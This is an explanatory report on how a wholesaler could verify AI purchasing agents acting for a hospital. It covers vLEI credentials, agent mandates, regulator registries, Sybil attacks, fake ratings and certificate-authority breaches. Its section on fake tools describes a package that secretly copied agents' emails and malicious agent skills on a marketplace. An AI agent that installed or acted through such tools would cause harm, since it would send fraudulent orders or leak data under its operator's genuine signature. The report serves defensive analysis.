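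An LEI is also public, so a fraudster can copy the hospital's code onto an agent card as easily as its logo. ANS has an optional field for the code. Courtney and colleagues mention a separate check of the organization "when applicable" but don't describe it. Without such a check, the code shows only which hospital the caller claims to represent.

### From GLEIF to the chief pharmacist

The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that lets the hospital prove that an LEI is its own. GLEIF approves companies as qualified issuers, which check and sign credentials for other organizations. GLEIF is at the top of this chain, and the wholesaler has to accept GLEIF's identifier as a trust anchor. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, an organization needs an ordinary LEI first and can then choose among the qualified issuers, which set their own fees.

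GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) lays down how the issuer must check the applicant. For St Anne's, the process would go like this:

1. Before signing a contract, the issuer verifies that the hospital's representative has the authority to sign for the hospital.
2. That representative appoints the people who will control the hospital's credential. There should be at least three if the hospital has enough suitable staff.
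3. The issuer checks each person's identity, either to a level defined in US government guidelines or through a recognized national digital identity such as Singapore's SingPass.
4. Everybody joins a live video call. The issuer's representative compares each person with their identity document, then sends a challenge that is unique to the session. Each person signs it, which shows that the people on the screen hold the keys.
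5. Two of the issuer's representatives sign the credential, and at least two of the hospital's people sign to accept it.

The framework forbids video filters and avatars on the call. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) applies the same ban when GLEIF checks the issuers themselves. But a live deepfake doesn't necessarily look like a filter, so the call probably adds less protection than it would have a few years ago. The identity check and the two-signature requirement still help.

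The hospital can then have a role credential issued to a named person, such as the chief pharmacist. Even without having met any of these parties, the wholesaler can use the complete chain to verify that GLEIF approved the issuer, the issuer identified the hospital, and the hospital gave this person that role.

This is much better evidence of identity than a domain check, but it isn't a licence. In the framework, GLEIF warns that a valid credential does not assert that its holder is honest, safe to do business with or compliant with any law. Kech (2026) is less careful in a September post, *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, claiming that a hardware key alone can't prove that an agent represents "a licensed importer in Rotterdam" but that the vLEI makes such proof possible. The vLEI could identify the importer and the person who acted for it, but evidence that the importer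 is licensed would have to come from whoever grants import licences.

GLEIF's format lets another body issue a credential with further facts about an organization and link it to the organization's vLEI. The medicines regulator could use such a credential to certify that the holder of a given LEI may buy morphine until a set date. That would solve the matching problem, because the identity and the licence would both refer to the same LEI. The wholesaler would still have to find out which key belongs to the regulator.

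### Does the chain reach the agent?

So far the chain ends at a person. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes one more link, an Agent Mandate Credential, which an authorized person would issue to an agent's key. The credential would list the kinds of action the agent may take, any limits on amounts, the permitted counterparties and the period of validity.

In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorizes an agent to exchange currencies up to a fixed limit. At St Anne's, the chief pharmacist could authorize the agent to order up to fifty ampoules of morphine at a time from named wholesalers during December. The agent would send the whole chain of credentials with its order. The wholesaler's software would check the order against this mandate and reject the one for two hundred ampoules, which it could not have done using an ordinary registry entry.

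A mandate with a limit on each order doesn't limit the total. The agent could place an order for fifty with each of four wholesalers, and each would see a valid request. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposed in October, handles this by keeping the limits in a record on the organization's side. Before an order goes ahead, the system reserves the amount against both the limit per transaction and the overall limit, then issues a credential that works only once. The drawback is that the hospital's record has to be reachable whenever the agent wants to buy something.

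The wholesaler cannot use any of this yet. GLEIF has not yet defined the mandate's data format or the interface a receiving company would use to verify it. It also has not decided whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to another agent. The working examples are prototypes. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes one called Agent-Anchor, a runner-up in one category of a GLEIF hackathon, which let a customer check during a call or chat that an agent came from the company it named.

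Renting an agent complicates the last link further. The hospital can keep the agent's key if it runs the agent itself, but if a cloud company runs it, that company may hold the key. Someone who broke into the company's systems could then use the hospital's mandate. GLEIF recommends that businesses dealing with each other host their own agents, which is realistic for a bank but less so for a small hospital.

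### How banks check who is calling

Banks in some countries already give unfamiliar companies' software access to accounts, after checking what those companies are authorized to do. Open banking laws let customers allow another company, such as the maker of a budgeting app, to see their account data or start payments. When the app connects, the bank faces nearly the same problem as the wholesaler, because it has never dealt with the company and may give access only to companies with the right authorization.

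In the UK, the check works like this:

1. The app's maker applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator. The FCA examines the business, its managers and its security, then enters it in a public register along with the services it may provide.
2. The company enrols in the Open Banking Directory, which compares the application with the FCA's register. The Directory issues certificates for the company's software, along with a "software statement". This is a signed file that gives the company's authorization number, its roles and the address of its keys.
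3. The app presents the software statement to a bank, which checks the Directory's signature and registers the app as a client.
4. On later calls the app uses mutual TLS to prove that it holds its key. The bank can check that the certificate is still valid and that the Directory still lists the company as authorized for the role in question.

The role matters because permission to read accounts doesn't include permission to start payments. The customer must also approve access to the account, in a separate step with the bank. The UK design therefore separates what the company may do in general from what this customer has agreed to, just as the wholesaler has to separate the hospital's licence from the pharmacist's approval.

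Under Australia's Consumer Data Right scheme, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) both accredits companies that want to receive data and keeps the register that banks consult. An applicant for full accreditation must show that it is fit to handle the data, that it has adequate security and insurance, and that customers can take disputes to an outside body.

| | United Kingdom | Australia |
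|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes the caller | The FCA | The ACCC |
| Who keeps the directory | Open Banking Limited, which the competition authority had the largest banks set up | The ACCC |
| What a bank can look up | The company, its software, its roles and their status | The company, its brands, its software products and the status of each |
| Approximate size | More than 300 regulated firms in 2022, most of them third parties and the rest account providers | About a hundred bank brands and a few dozen accredited companies in 2024 |

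The Australian register's layers would suit agents well. A company has one accreditation and can list several software products under it, each with its own status. If one product misbehaves, banks can refuse it without cutting off the company's other products, and if the company loses its accreditation, all its products lose access. A medicines regulator could list St Anne's once, with its licence, and list the purchasing agent's key under that entry.

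These registers work because a regulator with legal authority makes the underlying decision, and the entry records it in a form that software can check. The roles are also few and well defined. The law required banks to give authorized callers access, which made a list of those callers necessary. Wholesalers have no such obligation. Accreditation is also slow and expensive, which is one common explanation for Australia's modest numbers.

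Both registers apply only within their own borders. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes Project Aperta, in which the Bank for International Settlements and its partners tested LEI-based identity across borders with commercial banks and financial technology companies. A common identifier would let a bank abroad identify the company making a request, but the bank would still have to decide whether to accept the home regulator's authorization of that company.

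### A licence built into the signing key

Since 2005, American drug wholesalers have used a system even closer to what our wholesaler needs, the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA's) Controlled Substance Ordering System. The DEA licenses buyers of controlled drugs and issues certificates for signing electronic orders. Each certificate is tied to the buyer's DEA registration and specifies which legal classes of drugs the buyer may order. The supplier's software verifies the signature and checks that the DEA hasn't revoked the certificate and that the drug belongs to a permitted class.

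The body that grants the licence also certifies the key, so the supplier doesn't have to match records from a certificate authority (CA), a company register and a regulator. However, the regulator has to run its own CA, and a hospital needs a separate key for each regulator that works this way.

The DEA's rules, however, were written for people and allow only the certificate's holder to use the private key. An agent could presumably prepare the order for the pharmacist to sign, but the rules seem to bar it from signing on its own. A country that copied the system for agents would have to decide whether to relax that restriction.

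### Why an audit report isn't a licence

ANS handles accreditation much more loosely. Under the April draft, an operator can host an optional trust card, a signed file that describes its agent. The card lists "verifiable claims", which can refer to audit reports, compliance certificates and inventories of software components. GoDaddy says these attestations come from the agent's provider and go into the transparency log, and that partners can use them to filter agents.

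Suppose the hospital's card refers to a SOC 2 report and gives the report's hash. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of how well an organization protects its systems and data. As with AGNTCY's records, a matching hash would show the wholesaler that nobody had altered the report, but not that the report was true.

A genuine report that describes serious failures would also match its hash. A digital signature from the accounting firm would show who wrote the report, but the wholesaler would still need to know whether the firm was qualified to write it, and someone would have to read it.

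The label on a claim can also suggest more authority than the claim has. Courtney and colleagues give HIPAA compliance certificates as an example of what a card might contain. HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health records, and the US health department doesn't recognize or endorse private certifications of compliance with it, though such a certificate may reflect careful work by a consultant.

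A claim becomes an accreditation when its issuer has recognized authority over the subject. For morphine, the law names the regulator, so the wholesaler has little to decide about whose claim to trust. The chain is longer for security audits. In the UK, for example, the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses the firms that certify companies against the security standard ISO 27001. A company relying on one of those certificates can check whether UKAS has accredited the firm that issued it.

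Software could follow such a chain if the recognized bodies published their keys. The European Union already does this for electronic signatures. Each member state publishes a signed list of the providers it has approved, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. A similar list for medicines regulators would spare an exporter from finding each regulator's key separately.

ANS has nothing like this yet. Courtney and colleagues leave standardizing the types of claim and accrediting their issuers to future work. The W3C group on agent identity plans to define levels of trust and the requirements for each, which could help receiving organizations compare claims. Someone would still have to decide who may award those levels.

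### When the agent changes after its audit

The hospital's morphine licence stays valid when the hospital installs a new AI model, because the licence covers the hospital. An audit of the agent covers the software that the auditor tested, so it may be weak evidence about the software that replaces it. ANS relies on the operator to report such a change.

Hardware could provide better evidence. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports on an open standard, introduced in August, for hardware-backed evidence about running AI agents. An auditor could record a measurement of the software it tested, and the wholesaler could compare that with a measurement from the running agent. If they differed, the audit wouldn't apply to that agent.

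The measurement would change often, because a security patch alters it just as a new model does. A strict wholesaler would therefore reject the hospital's agent after every update until the auditor had approved the new version. Hospitals might then put off installing patches, which would make their agents less safe. GLEIF's mandates have the same problem, because they would be valid for a particular configuration of the agent. GLEIF describes proving that the agent is running the authorized configuration when it acts as an open problem.

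Auditors of ordinary software partly avoid this by examining how a company manages changes. A SOC 2 auditor, for instance, checks whether staff test and approve updates before installing them, so the report doesn't lapse with each new version. The same approach could work for agents if the operator reran an agreed set of tests after each change. Accreditation on this basis would be weaker evidence about the version that sent today's order, but the hospital could keep it up to date.

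An audit result should also state its limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates an agent's identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from a profile that makes a limited claim about the agent's reliability. A profile for the hospital's agent might cover routine orders of bandages but not controlled drugs. If the agent ordered controlled drugs, the wholesaler could see from the profile, but not from a general "audited" label, that the testing didn't cover the order.

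### Should the AI system have its own identifier?

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that individual instances of an AI system should have identifiers. An instance might be a single conversation with a chatbot, or one run of the hospital's purchasing agent. Anyone dealing with the instance could use its identifier to look up details such as safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They compared this to aircraft, where a registration identifies one plane and the model type links it to what is known about other planes of that model.

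This would be useful after something goes wrong. If the hospital were running thirty copies of its agent and one started placing wrong orders, the identifier would show which copy to stop. An investigator could also find other instances built on the same model. A later paper, *Provable Authority*, cites a proposal of this kind when explaining how to link AI systems to accountable parties.

An AI system is much harder to identify than a plane. Software can be copied in seconds, and an agent may combine one company's model with tools from several others, any of which can change. GLEIF argues that industries could take a long time to agree on a precise and permanent identity for agents, and that for now it may be enough to establish who controls an agent and what that party has allowed it to do. Kech adds that techniques for recognizing the underlying model are promising but not yet in production.

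That conclusion is right for a first order of morphine, although GLEIF, which oversees the identifiers for organizations, has an interest in it. The hospital or its supplier would have to issue an instance identifier, so the wholesaler would need to know who the issuer was before it could trust the identifier. The hospital could also easily combine the two approaches by signing a separate identifier for each running copy of its agent and placing it under the hospital's own LEI.

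## What stops mass registration and look-alike names?

An operator that can sign an identifier for every copy of its agent can create as many identifiers as it likes. St Anne's might want thirty for honest reasons, while a fraudster might want thirty thousand so it can pose as a different buyer with each one. Creating many identities to pose as many parties is called a Sybil attack.

Mass registration defeats any rule that counts each identity as a separate party. If a wholesaler gives every new customer a small amount of credit, one party can register many identities and collect the credit repeatedly. If the wholesaler trusts any agent that twenty others recommend, that party can write all twenty recommendations itself.

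### Why a system can't count its members

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) argued that a large network can't in practice limit each party to one identity without a central authority to vouch for who is who.

The argument starts from how little a computer can learn about strangers on a network. Two callers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one caller couldn't do alone. The wholesaler could, for instance, set each caller a puzzle: find a number that, hashed together with a random value, gives a result ending in twenty binary zeros. That takes about a million tries, and checking the answer takes one. Douceur proved four limits on schemes of this kind:

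- Parties have unequal resources. If the smallest clinic's old computer needs a minute for the puzzle, a fraudster with a thousand times the computing power can pass as a thousand clinics in the same minute.
- Everybody has to solve the puzzle at once. If callers may join on different days, one old computer can earn a new identity every day, without limit.
- Vouching doesn't help if enough of the vouchers are dishonest. If the wholesaler accepts anyone whom three members recommend, three fraudulent members can bring in as many fakes as they like.
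- Even honest vouchers have to test newcomers at the same time. Suppose 300 honest hospitals each set puzzles on their own schedule, and the wholesaler still requires three recommendations. A fraudster with one old computer can present a different identity to each group of three and end up with 100.

Many systems avoid these limits by relying implicitly on an authority. Douceur's examples include a file system that names its hosts through the DNS, which depends on ICANN, and a platform that uses keys built into devices, which depends on the company behind the hardware. Douceur warned that designers should know which authority they depend on, because a change in how it works can break their defences. The same applies to AGNTCY's directory and to ERC-8004, which can do without a central operator for storage but need one to distinguish a thousand separate parties from one party using a thousand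 identities.

The proof leaves one way out. A registry may not need to make fake identities impossible if it can make them unprofitable.

### When does a fake identity pay?

A fake identity is worth creating when it is expected to bring in more than it costs. Suppose the wholesaler sends new customers bandages on credit, a thief can resell a shipment for $200, and one fake hospital in fifty gets through. Each fake then brings in $4 on average. If the thief instead orders morphine worth $10,000 on the illegal market, each fake brings in an average of $200 at the same success rate.

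| What the fraudster buys for each fake hospital | Price | Average profit, bandages | Average profit, morphine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name under a domain it already owns | $0 | $4 | $200 |
| A new domain at the cheapest price | $0.49 | $3.51 | $199.51 |
| A .com domain at the usual wholesale price | $10.26 | −$6.26 | $189.74 |
| A UK company | about $130 | −$126 | $70 |
| A UK company with an LEI | about $190 | −$186 | $10 |

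The domain prices come from *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) by Interisle, a consultancy that studies online crime. Since February, the UK has charged £100 to register a company online. An LEI costs roughly $60 for the first year, though each issuer sets its own price.

With these numbers, requiring a ten-dollar domain is enough to stop the bandage fraud, but even requiring a company with an LEI doesn't quite stop the morphine fraud. A fake entry also earns more when more organizations accept it. If 25 wholesalers sent bandages to anyone in a certain registry, each fake would bring in $100 instead of $4, and the fraud would be profitable even after buying the .com domain. A popular registry therefore has to make its entries harder to get than an obscure one does.

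The table leaves out the risk of getting caught. The UK now requires company directors to verify their identity, so a fraudster needs a stolen identity or somebody willing to act as a front. This requirement probably deters more people than the £100 does.

### One domain, two billion agents

The first row of the table should worry registry operators most, because whoever owns a domain can create names under it for free. Putting six letters or digits in front of a 49-cent domain allows 36^6 combinations, or about 2.2 billion host names. A fraudster who owns the domain controls its DNS records and can use a script to pass the domain check for each name. Limiting registrations per agent name would not stop this.

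A limit per domain works better. If a registry accepted one new agent per domain, and domains cost 49 cents each, a thousand fakes would cost $490 instead of 49 cents. But many operators can share a domain, because free website hosts let strangers create names under the host's own. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) found more than 1.1 million such names used in attacks in one year, up 67 percent. A limit strict enough to stop the attackers would also restrict the host's other customers. Browser makers use a shared list of domains under which strangers can register names. A registry could use it too, but still wouldn't know which names had the same owner.

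Reputation has the same weakness. Under ANS, as Courtney and colleagues described it in April, a separate scoring service could keep an agent's history under its host name, so the history would survive a new software version. But an operator could drop a bad history at no cost by choosing another host name. The service could instead combine the records of all agents that share an LEI, but the LEI is optional, so an operator with a bad history would leave it out.

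The wholesaler should therefore attach credit limits and payment history to the operator. St Anne's would then keep its good record when it replaced its purchasing agent. The wholesaler would treat an agent whose operator it couldn't identify as a newcomer, however good the agent's ratings.

### Who buys domains by the thousand?

Interisle examined the domains that people created in 2025 under endings such as .com and .top, which ICANN oversees. It looked for them on the lists of addresses that security companies block for phishing, malware and scams. By May 2026, the lists contained 8.5 million of the 85 million new domains, or 10 percent. Interisle thinks criminals really bought closer to 20 percent. To get there, it projects that the lists will include 10.1 million by the end of the year, then adds two-thirds for related domains that the lists miss. The 10 percent is a count and the 20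 percent is an extrapolation. (Two of the study's sponsors, Spamhaus and SURBL, publish such lists.)

About 88 percent of the blocked domains were bought in bulk. Interisle counts a purchase as bulk when it includes at least ten blocked domains from one seller, each registered within ten minutes of the last. In the largest batch it found, one seller created 10,848 meaningless .bond names in just over five hours, or about one every two seconds.

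Checking new names against the lists wouldn't have been enough. The FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had traced to FUNNULL, a network that hosts online scams, and only 56.6 percent of them ever appeared on the lists Interisle monitors. Under .pink, FUNNULL registered one five-digit number after another. It kept buying domains, some from American sellers, after the US government sanctioned it.

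Price seems to matter a lot. Interisle cites research in which each dollar off the price of a domain was associated with 49 percent more malicious registrations. Malicious registrations were also 401 percent higher where sellers let software register domains or open accounts automatically. That is a concern for agent registries, since most of them want software to be able to register on its own.

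Identity checks may help. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape Studies* reported in 2024 that phishing was lower under country-code domains in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region whose operators verified customers thoroughly. This is only a correlation, and those domains may differ in other ways, such as price. Interisle now recommends strong identity checks for anyone buying domains in bulk, which would not affect a hospital that registers just one.

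These studies cover domains that criminals used mainly to deceive people. They don't measure how many fake agents exist, but a fake agent can use a domain name from the same registrars.

### Empty agents and cheap ratings

ERC-8004's blockchain registries for agents accept anyone who pays the network's fee. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating in these registries on three blockchains up to 13 May and found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum had both a valid description and at least one declared service, compared with 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base.

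The earliest entries contained even less information. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 entries, of which 2,144 linked to a description. The researchers were able to retrieve and read 72 of those descriptions.

An operator may reserve a number before its agent is ready, so an empty entry isn't necessarily fraudulent. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, but a large batch may belong to more than one operator. On Base, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 of them on to different accounts. A crude limit per account might have stopped the platform from signing up its users.

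The ratings look worse. ERC-8004 bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the ban by using a second account. A new account can't do much until somebody sends it money for fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for this by tracing each reviewer's first funding to its source and grouping reviewers who shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
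| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers who share a first funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some of the flagged reviewers may be independent, since strangers can share a funder if they bought their currency from the same exchange. But Xiong and colleagues also found that the largest groups rated many agents in a row with the same few scores and the same labels, which looks automated. At least 98.7 percent of ratings on each chain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

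*ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet*, a page by Sentinel8004, a small project that scans another blockchain, reports a simpler pattern in which 1,797 accounts raised the scores of three agents. Each account had exactly two transactions, one to receive money and one to leave a rating.

An attacker can cheaply raise an agent's average rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest possible rating is 100, raising the average to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect ones to reach 90, which costs about a cent on Base. But one rating would be enough, because ERC-8004 doesn't limit scores to 100. A single score of 130 brings the total to 450 and the average of the five ratings to 90. A rival could ruin St Anne's average just as cheaply with one large negative score.

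Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, which a single extreme score can't move far, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They would also limit each person's or organization's influence, however many accounts it has. That limit requires knowing which accounts belong together, which is again Douceur's problem.

### Fake tools

Fraud has occurred in some registries of agent tools. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on `postmark-mcp`, a package in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. The package let AI agents send email and used the name of Postmark, an email company that had nothing to do with it. The first fifteen versions worked as promised, but the sixteenth secretly sent a copy of every email to the package's developer.

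In February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 "skills" (add-on instructions and code for agents) on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. It judged 341 (about 12 percent) malicious and attributed 335 of those to one campaign. Some had misspellings of "ClawHub" as names. At the time, publishers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old.

Fake tools, like fake wholesalers, could hurt St Anne's. If its purchasing agent installed one, the orders would still carry the hospital's genuine signature, so the wholesaler would have no reason to doubt them.

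### A look-alike needs only one name

Higher prices do little to stop a fraudster who needs only one convincing identity. A fraudster who buys `hospital-orders.example` can get an entry in any registry that checks only domains, and the entry would be accurate because the fraudster controls that name.

The entry can make matters worse, because a clerk at the wholesaler who sees "verified" next to the name may stop asking questions. The help page about browsers' green company names had a similar effect in the 2007 experiment.

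Criminals already buy look-alike domains in bulk. Interisle found about 800 .bond domains that imitated British government sites, with names such as `uk-dwpc.bond`. Another set of 442 .pink domains began with "teleg" and was meant to steal Telegram users' logins. Only 77 of these appeared on the lists that Interisle monitors, and after several months the sellers or the registry had suspended 34. One toll-road scam used the host name `e-zpass.com-etcww.loan`, which looks like part of `e-zpass.com` but belongs to whoever bought `com-etcww.loan`.

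The hospital can't buy up every similar name. Changing one character of `st-annes` gives nearly 300 other valid names. Registering those under .com alone would cost close to $3,000 a year at the wholesale price, and the hospital still wouldn't own `st-annes-orders` or `st-annes-pharmacy`. A registry that refused names resembling existing ones could turn away a real hospital, because many are called St Anne's.

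### Does ANS solve its own example?

In the ANS draft's look-alike example, a company's payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, but an attacker has imitated the supplier's domain.

The attacker can register the look-alike with ANS too, and it can even pass at Gold if its domain has DNSSEC. ANS's check for a second operator at the same host name would not catch it, because the look-alike has a different host name.

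The optional evidence, an LEI or a certificate that names the organization, helps only a little because the attacker can leave both out and look like any other small business. For the evidence to help more, the payment agent would have to require it and compare it with supplier details from another source.

The public log is more useful because the supplier could watch it for similar names and raise the alarm, perhaps before the attacker sent an invoice. This would work only if the attacker chose to register. Age and history would also count against a domain bought last week, but they would count equally against an honest supplier's new domain.

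If the payment agent already has the supplier's domain on file from the contract, it will detect that the names don't match and refuse to pay. But an ordinary web certificate would have been enough for that comparison. ANS on its own doesn't solve the case that Courtney and colleagues use to introduce it.

Software's one advantage over people here is that it can compare names exactly. A program that has stored the name `st-annes.example` will never mistake `st-annnes.example` for it, but an AI model might make that mistake if a developer asks it to judge whether a name looks right.

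### Raising the price, and who can't pay it

The simplest defense against mass registration is a fee. *The 1,000 Agent Problem* (2026), a post by the agent marketplace Abba Baba, describes giving newcomers 20 points for a $1 donation. At that price, a thousand fakes would cost $1,000. That would deter a prankster, but it is only a tenth of the value of the morphine order above. A fee high enough to stop that fraud would also keep out village clinics.

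A refundable deposit is fairer to honest operators. If St Anne's leaves $500 with the registry for a year, it loses perhaps $25 in interest, while a fraudster who gets caught loses the whole $500. Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar stake for ratings, which the reviewer forfeits if someone successfully disputes the rating. However, somebody has to judge the disputes, and a public hospital may need months of approvals before it can put down a deposit.

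Waiting periods offer limited protection because fraudsters can register names in advance and let them age at almost no cost. Criminals already do this with domains, leaving them unused for months so that security systems stop treating them as new. Interisle counted 2.32 million domains registered in 2024 that first appeared on blocklists between June and December 2025. Waiting periods also delay legitimate organizations, such as a hospital that has just opened or changed its name in a merger and needs morphine the next day.

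Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes tying each identity to a physical chip. Many computers contain a TPM, a security chip with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and some USB security keys offer similar proof. In the top two of Drake's five tiers, each identity needs its own chip or token, which can't back any other identity. If a USB key costs $50, the keys for a thousand identities would cost $50,000.

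That is a real obstacle, but it hinders some registrants less than others. A company with five thousand office computers may already own five thousand suitable chips, which is Douceur's point about unequal resources. The chip also provides no information about its owner, so a fraudster's laptop qualifies as easily as the hospital's.

The cloud is a bigger difficulty because an agent on a rented server usually has a virtual TPM, which is software, and the cloud company can create as many of those as it wants. Drake therefore puts virtual TPMs in a lower tier. A wholesaler that accepted only the top two tiers would turn away many hospitals that rent their agents, unless the hospitals kept a USB key in the office for signing orders. Buyers of second-hand computers could also have trouble, because a chip that has backed one identity can never back another.

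Drake's design has also become more centralized. The May version let any organization with a domain run its own registry, so a chip could get a second identity from a registry that didn't share its records. In the October version, competing companies sign up agents for a single worldwide registry. Drake, whose company 1id.com already signs up agents, argues that one registry is necessary to stop a chip from being used twice. This is consistent with Douceur's argument that preventing duplicate identities generally requires a central authority. Drake's draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

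Checking legal identity is the strongest general remedy. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* explains that certification by an authority could eliminate Sybil attacks, but only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity. In practice, this takes manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive. Company registers don't enforce this limit, so one person may own a dozen companies, each with its own LEI. Requiring a registered company would also exclude independent researchers, volunteer clinics and businesses in countries where registration takes months.

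For morphine sales, the licence is a better defence against mass registration. The regulator approves hospitals one at a time, so nobody can obtain a thousand licences with a script. Even a fraudster with two billion agents can't use them to buy morphine from a wholesaler that checks licences. The fraudster can still impersonate a licensed hospital, unless the regulator publishes each hospital's domain or key next to its licence.

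### The address book

The best defence against look-alike names is a list of the customers the wholesaler already knows, with the domain and key of each. The wholesaler checks every order against this list, and a fraudster's name won't be on it, however plausible it looks.

The list excludes everybody new, including St Anne's on its first order. Known customers could introduce newcomers, and *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorizing payments between agents, limits the damage from bad introductions. It restricts what a group of agents can do according to how much trust honest agents outside the group extend to it. If the wholesaler's existing customers vouch for a newcomer up to $500 in total, the limit stays at $500 even if the newcomer creates a thousand more identities. However, an honest hospital that nobody knows has a limit of zero.

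For St Anne's, the wholesaler could phone the number in the regulator's records and ask for the hospital's domain and key fingerprint. The call takes a few minutes, once per customer, which would be practical for a wholesaler with a few hundred customers but not for a shop with a million.

After that, fraudsters can target the list itself. They already write to companies in a supplier's name to say that its bank details have changed, and they could do the same with a new domain or key. The wholesaler should accept such a change only if it is signed with the old key, or if the supplier confirms it in another call to the number the wholesaler looked up itself.

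## What happens when the registry operator is wrong, hacked or dishonest?

The wholesaler's own address book covers only the customers it has already phoned. For all others, the wholesaler relies on the registry operator, which can make mistakes, lose control of its servers or lie. Agent registries are too new to have much of a track record, but all three failures have occurred among certificate authorities (CAs), which have vouched for names on the web for about thirty years.

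### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. Browsers accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government used them for online services. According to Fox-IT's final report on the breach, *Black Tulip* (2012), an intruder first broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The machines that signed certificates were in a secured room, on a part of the network with no direct route from the internet. The intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other computers inside the company, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

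DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for `*.google.com`, which covers names such as `mail.google.com`. Somebody soon used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran who thought they were connected to Google.

Many browsers check with the issuing CA that a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's server logged requests from browsers that received the false one. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the requests ran from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. Fox-IT counted 298,140 different network addresses, 95 percent in Iran. This is only a rough measure of the number of victims, because many people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers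 never sent the request.

A Gmail user in Iran, not DigiNotar, discovered the fraudulent Google certificate. Chrome contained a short list of the CAs that Google used, and it warned the user because the certificate came from a different one.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but called its list incomplete. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's CAs. The logs were mostly on those same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a clean log proved nothing. The software may even have been able to make a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. Nobody could separate the good certificates from the bad, so Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of them, as CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case file from NATO's cyber defence centre, records. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September. (Its owner, VASCO,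 had claimed that the breach would have little material effect on the business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.)

### Any authority could vouch for any name

A browser accepted a certificate for any name from any certificate authority (CA) on its list, so Google's users were only as safe as the worst-run CA on that list. DigiNotar's failure therefore put them at risk even though Google had never been its customer.

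Suppose a browser trusts 100 CAs, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of a serious break-in this year. If only one of them could vouch for St Anne's, the hospital's risk of being impersonated would be 0.5 percent. Because all of them can, the chance that at least one intruder could impersonate it is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent. This calculation assumes that break-ins are independent, which was doubtful even in 2011. The DigiNotar intruder left a signature in a script, and investigators had found the same signature after an attack on another CA, Comodo, that March.

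The Comodo attack is the closer parallel to ANS. The attacker obtained nine certificates by using the account of a partner firm that checked applicants for Comodo, without breaking into Comodo's signing machines. Such a firm is called a registration authority, and ANS also has registration authorities that check its applicants.

A domain owner can now partly limit who issues certificates for its domain by publishing a CAA record in the DNS that names the permitted CAs. Since 2017, every public CA has had to check for this record before issuing a certificate. The check stops an honest CA that isn't named from issuing a certificate to a thief who chose it for its lax checks. It wouldn't have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who could ignore the record.

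### Fooling an honest operator

A CA can also follow its procedures and still certify the wrong party, because domain validation relies on the network between the CA and the applicant.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to, and they mostly take each other's announcements on trust. An attacker who runs a network can announce the hospital's addresses and receive the hospital's traffic for as long as other networks accept the announcement. The attacker then asks a CA for a certificate in the hospital's name. The CA looks for its token on the hospital's web server, but the request goes to the attacker's machine, which returns the token. Once the CA issues the certificate, the attacker withdraws the announcement. The attack can take minutes, and the certificate remains valid long afterward.

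Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues tried this attack on the real internet in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), using their own domains and addresses so that nobody else's traffic was affected. They got certificates from all five CAs they tested: Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign. They estimated from 1.8 million certificates that an attacker could do the same to the great majority of domains. In February 2022, thieves rerouted traffic for a domain of the South Korean company Kakao, obtained a certificate for it and served an altered script to users of KLAYswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, stealing about $1.9 million.

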